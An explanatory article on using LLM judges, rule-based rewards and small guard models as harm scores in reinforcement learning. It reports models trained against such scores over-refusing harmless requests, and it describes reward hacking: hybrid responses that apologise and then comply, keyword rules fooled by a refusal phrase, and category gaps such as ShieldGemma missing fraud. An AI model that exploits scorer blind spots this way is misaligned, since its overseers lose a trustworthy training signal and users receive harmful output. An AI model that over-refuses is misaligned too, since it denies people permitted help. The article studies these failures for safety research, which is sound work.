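# Large language model judges and small guard models as harm rewards in reinforcement learning

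## What is a harm reward, and what can supply one?

A harm reward is a number that a training program assigns to a language model's response according to how harmful the response appears to be. It is used in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training a chatbot. By then, the developers have already trained the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and usually also to imitate good answers to sample questions. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the developers want the model to stop helping with fraud or bomb-making, the score has to reflect harm.

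In the classic version of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a network that developers fit to human annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Those choices are slow and expensive to collect, and they become outdated when the safety rules change. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives the second problem as a reason for replacing much of the human labelling with a model's judgments. Developers can now choose between two kinds of automatic scorer. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) with instructions to score a response. A guard model is usually much smaller, and its developers have fine-tuned it solely to label text as safe or unsafe.

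### One step of training

The loop has four stages: the model receives prompts, it writes responses, a scorer turns the responses into rewards, and an algorithm updates the model's parameters (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, for example, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained several models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Their pool held 12,000 prompts, of which 40% asked for something harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary instructions.

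At each step the program draws 32 prompts, and the model being trained writes eight responses to each, 256 in all. The responses differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Every response to a harmful prompt then goes to the scorer, which returns a probability $p$ that the response is harmful, and the reward is $1 - p$. A refusal might get a harm probability of 0.02 and a reward of 0.98, while a working recipe for a nerve agent should get a reward close to zero. The algorithm then updates the model slightly before the next step. After 300 steps the model has written 76,800 responses.

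No response has a human label when the program needs its reward, because the current version of the model writes each one during training and nobody could have labelled it in advance. Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 responses from the last 50 steps, but used those labels to audit the scorer, not to compute the reward. Labels on the prompts do not help much, because the response to a harmful request, such as one for explosives, may be a refusal, a chemistry lesson or a set of instructions, and the reward has to distinguish between these.

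Training on a fixed set of responses avoids the need for fresh scoring. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues sample responses once from a frozen copy of the model, discard those that the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B labels unsafe, and fine-tune on the rest. This takes far less sampling. But the responses come from the initial model, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, explains that this matters more as training goes on, because the current model's outputs start out similar to the initial model's and then drift away from them. Online training, in which the model learns from its own latest output, uses fresh scores to correct what the model does now.

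### How the algorithm uses the number

Whether a reward of 0.7 is good depends on the prompt. It may be excellent for a prompt that nearly always leads to a harmful response and poor for a request to plan a picnic. Both of the common algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether the response becomes more or less likely.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward from the text so far. If the reward is higher than predicted, the response's tokens become more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping to prevent excessively large updates. For every token, PPO divides the probability under the updated model by the probability before the update. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 (0.8 to 1.2, say)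 in the direction the reward favours, moving it further does not improve the objective.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. Its baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt together with the response itself. For response $i$ in a group with rewards $r$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

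where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Suppose four responses earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages come to roughly +1.1, +0.8, −0.8 and −1.1. The first two responses become more likely and the last two less.

This arithmetic matters when choosing a scorer. A scorer that is too strict by the same amount on every response does no damage under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes the excess. If every response in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt, and this happens often with a plain safe/unsafe verdict. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.54, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.46 yield exactly the same advantages as the four above, although a gap of a few hundredths may be only noise in the scorer.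 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as a known bias of GRPO, and some variants omit the division.

Both algorithms usually include a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's token probabilities drift from those of a frozen reference copy. The penalty slows all changes, good or bad, so it cannot correct a wrong score.

### Four scorers

The quickest scorer to set up is an LLM judge with a rubric, a written statement of what to look for and how to score it. In one arm of their experiments, Lee and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller general models, to judge every response to a harmful prompt. They asked it whether the response meaningfully helped to cause harm to people, property or society, and gave a reward of 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Researchers can change what counts as harm by editing the judge's prompt.

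A rule-based reward (RBR), a method from Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, replaces the single broad question with many narrow yes/no statements about the response, called propositions, such as "contains an apology". An LLM judge evaluates each proposition, and the method adds a weighted sum of the judge's answers to the reward.

Guard model families include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen Team fine-tuned it on more than 1.19 million labelled samples, according to its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Given a prompt and a response, it returns a label of "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", along with a category of harm and whether the response was a refusal. A program can turn the safety label into a reward by assigning 1 to "safe" and 0 to the other two. Anyone who uses Qwen3Guard unmodified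 also adopts its harm categories, which include politically sensitive falsehoods and copyright violations.

The fourth scorer is a reasoning guard, which has features of both LLM judges and guard models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, of 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each takes a content policy (written rules defining what counts as harmful) and a piece of text, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a label. OpenAI fine-tuned them for classification, like other guard models, but the developer supplies the policy with every call, as with an LLM judge. An ordinary classifier has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples and needs retraining when they change. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the reasoning guards, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

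Jev, the commercial scorer that Lee and colleagues named their paper after, also falls between the two categories. It answers a question written by the customer, as a judge does, but returns only a probability and no text, somewhat like a guard. For training, the category matters less than whether the rules can be edited, whether the output is a label or a graded number, and how much text the scorer must write to produce it.

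### Counting the mistakes

All scorers make mistakes, of two kinds. A missed harm is a harmful response that the scorer passes as safe, and a false alarm is a harmless response that it marks as harmful. Take an imaginary scorer and 1,000 responses, 100 of which human annotators consider harmful:

| | Scorer marks harmful | Scorer passes as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (missed harm) | 100 |
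| Harmless | 40 (false alarms) | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the scorer catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of responses it marks as harmful that are harmful, here 80 of 120, or about 67%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, here 0.73. Researchers prefer F1 to accuracy because harmful responses are often rare. This scorer is right 94% of the time, but one that marked every response harmless would be right 90% of the time and catch nothing. A weakness of F1 for judging harm rewards is that it counts a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, although they push the model in different directions during training.

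The row labels are also open to question, because annotators judged what was "harmful" under some content policy, and policies differ. The Qwen Team added its "controversial" label because public datasets label borderline text differently, so some of a scorer's apparent errors may reflect a difference between its policy and the annotators' policy.

A scorer that returns probabilities is well calibrated if they match the actual frequencies. For example, about 30% of the responses to which it gives a harm probability of 0.3 should be harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts responses into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between mean probability and actual frequency across bins, weighting each bin by the number of responses in it. A well-calibrated scorer can still make confident misses, where it gives a harmful response a high probability of being safe.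 If 1,000 responses each get a harm probability of 0.02 and the scorer is perfectly calibrated, around 20 of them are harmful, and all 20 receive a reward of 0.98.

Over-refusal, in which a model refuses a request it should answer, is a fault of the trained model rather than the scorer. Lambert gives the example of early chat models that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. A scorer's false alarms can teach a model to over-refuse. A scorer that never raises a false alarm can also teach this, because a refusal contains nothing harmful, so a model that refuses everything gets the full harm reward on every prompt. Developers therefore seldom use a harm reward alone. For borderline and ordinary prompts, Lee and colleagues instead reward the model for not declining or deflecting the request.

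### Why a good filter may make a bad reward

Most guard models began as deployment filters, which check what users type and what a chatbot is about to send back. A scorer that works well as a filter may not work as well in training, because the text it scores there comes from a different source.

Most of the text a filter checks comes from authors who are not trying to get past it. Some users do try, but they have a limited number of attempts, and a successful attempt does not change the chatbot. In training, the model produces thousands of responses, a scorer rates each one, and training shifts the model toward those with higher scores. The model can therefore learn to exploit the scorer's errors without any intention to deceive. Suppose all eight responses to a harmful prompt are harmful, and the scorer catches seven but passes one, perhaps because it has the tone of a safety lecture. The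 rewards are seven 0s and one 1. Under GRPO, the missed response gets an advantage of about +2.6, and the others get about −0.4 each. A filter that made this error would miss one harmful response in eight, but in training the error strongly reinforces harmful content in the tone of a lecture.

Lambert treats this as over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. He connects it with Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A test on a fixed set of responses is therefore far better evidence that a guard or judge will work as a filter than that it will work as a reward. Lee and colleagues argue that such tests cannot detect a failure that appears only under optimization, because the model has not yet learned to write the responses that would reveal it. *DeepSeekMath*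 addresses a related concern by retraining its reward model on fresh samples as the trained model changes, whereas an off-the-shelf guard or judge normally stays fixed.

Exploitation is not inevitable. A blind spot does harm only if the trained model finds it often enough for the rewards to reinforce it, and the KL penalty makes blind spots far from the original model's usual outputs harder to reach. A separate difference is that a filter only has to block or pass a response, while a reward must rank several responses to the same prompt, including several bad ones. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) argues on this basis for a scorer built for training that returns a graded score instead of a binary judgment.

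A comparison of judges and guards as harm rewards thus has to cover cost, delay and resistance to manipulation as well as accuracy on labelled text. Cost matters because a run like the one above needs tens of thousands of verdicts, and scoring each response on twenty questions multiplies that number. Delay matters because, in the basic form of the loop, the update cannot begin until the last score is back, and expensive processors may sit idle in the meantime. Resistance to manipulation concerns how far rewording a response can move its score without changing the harm.

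## How does a rubric or a set of rules become a reward?

An LLM judge can give a response one overall score, or many small verdicts that a formula combines, as in the rule-based reward that Mu and colleagues developed at OpenAI. They released their judge prompts and code with the paper, so a reader can follow each step from the policy to the trained model.

### From policy to propositions

The method starts from two sets of written rules, a content policy and a behaviour policy. The content policy sorts users' requests into categories. Mu and colleagues wrote a simplified one for their experiments, covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns a type of response to each category. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A request for methods of self-harm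 should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's distress and gently encourages them to seek help, but withholds the methods. The third type is compliance, which applies to ordinary requests and to harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to classify a hateful sentence.

The behaviour policy sets standards for qualities that a plain harm score does not measure. For example, a refusal that insults the user is worse than a polite one, though no more dangerous. Human annotators with loose instructions tend to judge these qualities by their own preferences. In one of OpenAI's experiments, annotators judging replies to self-harm requests favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to a person in another country.

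Mu and colleagues next broke the two policies into 21 propositions, such as "refers to itself in the third person", "uses judgmental language" and "responds with content that is unsafe". The same proposition can count for or against a response, depending on the type of response the behaviour policy prescribes. For example, a soft refusal is required to encourage the user to seek professional help, but doing so counts against a hard refusal.

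Splitting the task this way is meant to improve accuracy. Mu and colleagues observed in their own work that language models classify more reliably when they answer one specific question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rate a response against a long policy. They give no measured comparison.

The reward can be wrong even when the judge assesses every proposition correctly, because the program also has to know which type of response a prompt calls for in order to apply the right rules. OpenAI labelled the training prompts automatically, and human labellers agreed with 85% of the "comply" labels, 90% of the "hard refusal" labels and 96% of the "soft refusal" labels. Where the labellers disagreed, if they were right, the reward pushed the model towards the wrong kind of answer.

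### From propositions to features

For each proposition, the judge receives a prompt with a description of the relevant policy, a few worked examples and an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". The program then reads the probabilities the judge assigns to those two tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.06, a simple estimate of the probability that the proposition holds is 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94. The judge generates very little text, and the estimate is a graded number, so two responses that would both get "yes" can still receive different rewards.

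The judge was a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions without training it to refuse anything. Mu and colleagues found that it labelled disallowed content with higher precision, meaning fewer false alarms. A model trained to refuse may too readily label any mention of a sensitive subject a violation, although the paper does not test this explanation.

The formula uses the probabilities of five classes as well as those of the propositions. The classes are "ideal", "minimum acceptable style", "unacceptable", "illogical" and "disallowed". The program multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define each class, then rescales the five results to sum to 1. The classes can express combinations of propositions, which a weighted sum of separate propositions cannot. For example, a hard refusal is ideal only if it apologises, declines and contains nothing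 disallowed, and the product is low if any of these conditions fails. Each proposition or class probability is a "feature". A hard refusal has 20 features (15 propositions and the five classes), a soft refusal has 23 and compliance has 18.

The researchers used human labels only at this stage. They labelled 518 synthetic responses by hand, 268 for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals, and marked which propositions were true of each. They then ran the judge on this set, looked at its mistakes, reworded its prompts and ran it again, without training any parameters on the labels. Rewording has limits because the judge's accuracy also depends heavily on its size.

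### Fitting the weights

The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI trained on human judgments of helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. A positive weight makes the feature desirable and a negative one makes it a fault. The sum has to be large enough to overrule the helpfulness score when that score favours a harmful answer. If it is much larger than that, the helpfulness score no longer has any influence.

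Mu and colleagues found suitable weights by fitting them to synthetic examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts they had a helpful-only model write four responses to order. For a request that calls for a hard refusal these were one perfect refusal, two with flaws such as judgmental language, and one with the disallowed content. Automatic filters, including the propositions themselves, checked that each response had the intended traits, and the program sampled again if it did not. The ranking of the four then followed from the rules, so no person had to compare them. The procedure minimises a hinge loss over all pairs in which the rules rank $y_a$ above $y_b$:

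$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of such pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss when the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Otherwise, the loss grows with the shortfall. The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about twenty weights for each response type. Around 300 prompts per category were enough.

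In an invented example, a user asks for a working phishing email, and the formula has only four features, weighted +0.5 for an apology, +1.0 for a statement of inability to help, −0.6 for judgmental language and −1.5 for disallowed content. The judge's probabilities for three responses might be as follows.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Apology | Declines | Judgmental | Disallowed | Weighted sum | Total |
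|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | +1.40 | 1.60 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 | +0.40 | 0.90 |
| The phishing email | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 | −1.40 | 0.00 |

The helpfulness model ranks the phishing email first because it does what the user asked. Adding the weighted features reverses the order. The ideal refusal now scores 1.6 above the email, so that pair adds no loss. It scores only 0.7 above the scolding refusal, which leaves a loss of 0.3, and the scolding refusal scores 0.9 above the email, which leaves a loss of 0.1. A heavier penalty on judgmental language would widen the gap between the two refusals but narrow the gap between the scolding refusal and the email, so the penalty on disallowed content would also have to increase.

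Adding up scores for separate virtues can let them offset a serious failure. In the same example, a fourth response might apologise, say it cannot help, and then supply the email anyway. With probabilities of 0.96, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.94, its weighted sum is −0.06, and with a helpfulness score of 1.4 its total is 1.34, well above the scolding refusal. The class features offer some protection, since the product for "ideal", before rescaling, is about 0.88 for the true refusal and 0.05 for the hybrid. But the fitting procedure corrects only the rankings of responses it is given, and the four synthetic responses to a prompt may not include such a hybrid.

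Developers can check the formula before starting reinforcement learning. On held-out prompts, with the largest judge, the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for compliance. These rates are low, but the test responses came from the same synthetic process as the data used to fit the formula.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, at +1 for "ideal", −1 for "disallowed", and +1/3 and −1/3 for the levels between them. In tests on a smaller trained model, hand-set weights gave somewhat more safety and more over-refusal than fitted ones, and the overall scores were close. Style differed much more. Only 2.9% of hard refusals had the ideal form with the hand-set weights, compared with 67.5% when the researchers multiplied those weights by ten and 76.7% with fitted weights. The original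 hand-set weights were probably too small relative to the helpfulness score for the rules to affect style.

### What training on the reward achieved

OpenAI's main experiment compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size, all trained with PPO. The first used only helpfulness data. For the second, experienced annotators rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, and OpenAI added those ratings to the reward model's training data. The third used the rule-based reward. Researchers from the team then judged the responses without knowing which model had produced them.

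| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe prompts without over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, not of a scorer's precision and recall, so it measures the balance between safety and usefulness. The rule-based reward scored highest on this measure, but the model trained with human safety data was safer. That model produced no disallowed content, but it refused about one safe request in seven. A developer who cares far more about missed harm than about over-refusal could reasonably prefer it.

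The result is also less certain than the three scores make it look. The human evaluation contained 283 prompts that called for compliance and only 70 that called for a hard refusal. The rule-based reward's 1.3-point lead over helpfulness data alone is barely larger than the uncertainty, since the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. Its 5.4-point lead over human safety data is much more certain. Mu and colleagues also define safety as the share of completions without disallowed content. If that share covers all the prompts, as the wording suggests, the many harmless ones raise every model's score, which would help explain how a model without safety training reached 93.6%. That model did much worse on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

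The top models ranked in the same order in a larger automated evaluation with 1,338 prompts, scoring 94.4 for the rule-based reward, 92.1 for helpfulness data and 91.1 for human safety data. But the evaluation used the same propositions and the same kind of judge as training. The researchers kept the evaluation prompts separate from the training prompts and left out the fitted weights, but a blind spot in the judge would still distort both training and evaluation. They acknowledge that correlated errors may remain.

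The comparison with human data depends partly on how OpenAI collected that data. The first model trained on the ratings refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers repaired the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50, and the 91.7 figure comes from the model trained on the repaired data. This failure supports their argument for applying rules directly, because a reward model can fail to learn an instruction if its training data contains too few examples of it. However, better data might also have improved the model trained on human ratings.

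The reward was only partly responsible for the result, because OpenAI also fine-tuned the model on the "ideal" synthetic responses before reinforcement learning. The two steps contributed about equally in separate tests on a smaller model, where F1 was 89.9 with helpfulness data only, 92.3 with the fine-tuning but no rules, 92.2 with the rules but no fine-tuning, and 94.1 with both.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used rule-based rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI acknowledges that rules suit tasks with clear requirements but are hard to write for subjective ones, such as judging whether an essay is good.

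### One score for the whole response

The alternative is a holistic rubric, under which the judge gives a single verdict on the entire response. The yes/no question that Lee and colleagues put to gpt-4o-mini is the simplest kind. A holistic rubric needs no synthetic data or weights. But it leaves the judge to weigh a rude refusal against a slightly informative one, and the developers cannot see which part of the rubric produced the score.

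OpenAI used a fuller version in deliberative alignment, a method it published in December 2024 for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. During reinforcement learning, a judge with access to OpenAI's written safety specifications scores the final answer against them. Nobody has to translate the specifications into propositions, so the judge can apply a clause that a list of 21 statements would have left out. Mu and colleagues had found judging less reliable on long, layered tasks like this one, but their judge gave immediate yes/no answers, and a model that reasons first may do better. OpenAI hides the trained model's reasoning from the judge during this stage to avoid rewarding the model for reasoning that merely looks safe.

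Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, take the opposite view on that last point. They argue that reasoning can reveal harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal, and that giving the reasoning and answer a single safety score encourages the model to exploit that score. Their reward lies between a holistic rubric and a list of propositions. GPT-4o gives each response to a harmful prompt four scores between 0 and 1: whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the response is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful beyond the refusal. The reward is the sum of the four scores, with equal weights that the researchers chose by hand. When they gave one component four times the weight of the others, training became unstable.

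The judge's prompts are small rubrics. For the reasoning score, the judge awards half a point if the reasoning covers all the key risks of the request and half a point if it contains no harmful detail, and is instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt. For the malicious-content score, a safe answer gets 0.5, one that is both safe and useful gets 1, and anything else gets 0. The judge writes a brief reason before each score, so every verdict requires more text than a yes/no token. Each of these two scores has only three possible values. Adding several scores makes ties between responses less likely, which matters for GRPO, the algorithm that Sun and colleagues used.

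They reduced the judge's discretion further with guidelines for each prompt. Before training, a second language model writes down what good reasoning about that particular request should mention, which harmful content might appear, and what safe advice would be helpful. The judge then has a checklist for phishing emails when it scores a response about phishing emails. To test the idea, Sun and colleagues compared judges' scores with human scores and measured the average error:

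| Judge | Error without guidelines | Error with guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.158 | 0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.279 | 0.201 |

The guidelines cut error by 36% for GPT-4o and by 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Even with the guidelines, Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate than GPT-4o without them. In a separate check, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 90% to 94% of judgments, depending on the score. Sun and colleagues note that the judge could still be systematically biased despite this agreement.

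On a benchmark called Beyond Safe Answer, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model trained by GRPO with a single safety verdict gave final answers about as safe as those from the full four-score method (98.8% against 98.9%), but its reasoning was much less safe (27% against 78%). The four scores may not explain the whole gap in reasoning, because the full method also includes a preliminary round of fine-tuning, a selection of prompts by difficulty and a correction that protects the model's mathematical and coding skills. The full method also directly rewards what the benchmark measures. Tests that removed one score at a time give cleaner evidence of the scores' effect. Without the malicious-content score, the model's success in resisting a set of jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) fell from 98.4% to 66.4%. It fell to 89.6% without the score for identifying danger and to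 93.2% without the one for consistency.

Using the more accurate judge raised the trained model's safety scores only slightly. The model averaged 98.7% on two safety benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge and 97.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, up from 52.6% before training. Both results are so close to 100% that these benchmarks could hardly show a larger difference, and an automatic guard model decided which responses counted as safe.

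A rubric that covers only harmful prompts also gives the model no reward for answering harmless ones, and a better judge cannot fix this. When Sun and colleagues trained a model without rewards for harmless prompts, its refusal rate on harmless requests in three test sets rose from 5% to 48%. They then added mirrored scores for harmless prompts, which reward reasoning that concludes the request is innocent and answers that help. The refusal rate fell to 22%, and average safety dropped from 99.0% to 96.1%. The "comply" rules in OpenAI's method serve the same purpose.

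Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, tracked this failure during a training run. The safety reward rose quickly in the first 40 steps and then stayed near its maximum of 1.0, while over-refusal kept rising until about step 100. They attribute the later rise to words such as "exploit", which the model had learned to treat as a reason to refuse. Once nearly every response scored close to 1, the reward provided little further training signal. Their method includes training on harmless prompts that contain the same trigger words, with a helpfulness reward that penalises refusals. The full method, which has other components, reduced over-refusal by more than 58%.

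### Rules that match words

The rules that take the least compute don't need a judge. A program can search a response for "I can't help" or for forbidden terms and return a reward immediately. These keyword rules only check whether certain characters are present. Propositions can look similar, but a language model has to judge them from the meaning of the response.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a reward that failed badly in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. They were training a guard model to label users' requests as harmful or harmless and to explain each label. Their first reward measured keyword overlap with a reference answer, and it rose to almost 1.0 within the first six training steps. That rise alone could have reflected rapid learning, but the reward also accepted a response that contradicted itself. The response first called a request harmless, then explained that the user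 was looking for places that sell alcohol without checking ages, and concluded that helping would be harmful. It contained the expected label, and the reward did not penalize the contradiction.

Huang and colleagues replaced the keywords with an LLM judge. The judge gives a reward of 1 only if the output contains exactly one valid label, the label matches the reference, and the explanation is consistent with both. This reward rose more slowly, and they report that it tracked real improvement in the explanations.

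Their experiment trained a guard model to produce labels and explanations, and a chatbot's answers may allow different ways to game the reward. The weakness would still transfer easily to chatbots. For example, a rule that rewards the words "I can't help with that" would give full marks to a response that opens with them and then gives the harmful recipe. The replacement judge would transfer less well, because it compared each output with a correct answer, and a chatbot's new responses don't come with one.

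## How does a small guard model become a reward?

To use a small guard model as a reward, the training program sends it a prompt and a response, reads the probability of one token, and converts that probability into a reward. This requires no rubric or fitted weights. The guard's developers have already done the hard work of choosing a list of harms and labeling thousands of examples according to it. The guard's training data therefore defines what counts as harmful, as the judge's prompt does in a rule-based reward.

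### Llama Guard 3 1B

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general model from Meta, to read a list of harm categories and a conversation and then give a verdict. Most later guards follow this pattern. Llama Guard 3 1B, which Meta released in 2024, does the same job with about one billion parameters.

Meta's model card for *Llama-Guard-3-1B* lists Llama 3.2 1B as the base model and gives 13 harm categories, based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. The categories range from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation and false information about elections. The English training examples are responses that Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote to prompts from hh-rlhf, a public set of conversations from Anthropic. Meta added human and synthetic conversations in other languages.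 To reduce false alarms, it also added harmless prompts that language models often refuse.

The prompt template in Meta's *Llama Guard 3* documentation starts with an instruction to check either the user's or the chatbot's messages for unsafe content. The list of categories follows, then the conversation, then a request to assess only the last message. To score a response, the program has to include the user's message as well, because whether a response is harmful can depend on the question. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

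The simplest reward is 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". A graded reward is 1 minus the probability that the guard assigns to "unsafe" as its first token, so the guard never has to write the second line. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the card for the larger model, describes this way of getting a score, which should also work for the 1B model because it uses the same output format. Off-the-shelf software may discard the graded number. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper that returns the label and the categories but no score. With that wrapper, eight responses of varying harmfulness could all get the same "unsafe" label, which would give GRPO no training signal.

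### The 440-megabyte version

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a compressed version that Meta also made for phones. The researchers first pruned the model, deleting the parts of the network that contributed least to its output. They ran about 1,000 batches of text through the model to measure each part's contribution, cut the model to 12 layers with narrower internals, and fine-tuned what was left. At that point it had 1,123 million parameters.

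The fine-tuning used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities as well as the correct labels. The larger model, called the teacher, was Llama Guard 3 8B. Distillation suits a model that will supply graded rewards, because the small guard learns how uncertain the teacher's prediction was for each example. It probably also learns some of the teacher's mistakes.

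Meta's engineers next shrank the output layer. A Llama model computes a score for each of about 128,000 possible tokens, but Llama Guard uses only 20 of them in its answers, such as "safe", "unsafe", "S" and the digits. Keeping only the connections for those 20 reduced the layer from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000 without changing the verdicts. The engineers then stored each weight in 4 bits. At half a byte each, the remaining 860 million or so parameters take up roughly 430 megabytes, close to the released model's 440 megabytes.

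The guard's small size is still convenient on training clusters, even though they have far more memory than phones. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, so the compressed guard could fit on the same processor. In English, Meta measured an F1 of 0.904 for the compressed guard and 0.899 for the uncompressed 1B model, though results were worse in some other languages.

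### ShieldGemma 2B

Google's ShieldGemma checks for one harm at a time. In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The training data was mostly synthetic. Google's Gemini models generated 100,000 user messages and prompt-response pairs, and the researchers added 20,000 harder or more varied examples and 14,000 from the hh-rlhf dataset.

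Having people label all 134,000 examples would have been expensive, so the researchers selected 15,000. They chose examples across different topics, favouring those that were hard for an earlier Gemma model to classify, with a harm probability near 0.5. Three raters labelled each example, and the researchers used the majority label. They kept 4,500 examples for testing and trained on the other 10,500, half of which were responses. They also made extra copies with the identity terms swapped, for example replacing one nationality with another, so that the guard would not treat the mention of a particular group as a sign of harm.

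A ShieldGemma prompt casts the model as an expert on content policies. It shows the user's message and the chatbot's response, states one safety principle, such as "No Hate Speech", and asks whether the response violates it. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". The template then asks for step-by-step reasoning, but Google's *ShieldGemma model card* explains that the models are meant to run in scoring mode, where the program reads the probabilities of the two tokens and stops. The formula for the harm probability is

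$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where $LL$ is the logarithm of a token's probability. The developer sets $T$, which controls how sharply the score responds to the difference between the two tokens, and $\alpha$, which pulls the score towards 0.5. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the values Zeng and colleagues used in their tests, $p$ is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". OpenAI's judge can score a proposition in the same way.

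When $T=1$ and the two tokens share nearly all the probability, $\alpha$ turns every score $p$ into $(p+\alpha)/(1+2\alpha)$, so with $\alpha=0.1$ a score of 0.9 becomes 0.83. GRPO cancels this shift and shrinkage when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Changing $T$, however, alters the relative spacing between scores, so it can change the advantages.

To get one number from several harms, Zeng and colleagues took the highest probability. A harm reward could then be

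$$r = 1 - \max_h p_h$$

where $p_h$ is the probability for harm $h$. An average would work badly. If a response scores 0.96 for dangerous content and 0.02 for each of three other harms, the average is only about 0.26. The maximum keeps the 0.96, although it also means that a false alarm on any one harm is enough to sink the reward. Each harm needs its own query, so four harms take four calls per response.

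### What a list of harms leaves out

The reward for writing a phishing email can depend on which guard model's list of harms is used. Llama Guard's category for non-violent crime includes fraud, scams and hacking. ShieldGemma targets sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment, and none of those definitions mentions fraud. Its examples of dangerous content include firearms, explosives, terrorism and suicide. A model trained with ShieldGemma as its only harm reward might therefore get close to the maximum reward for writing the email.

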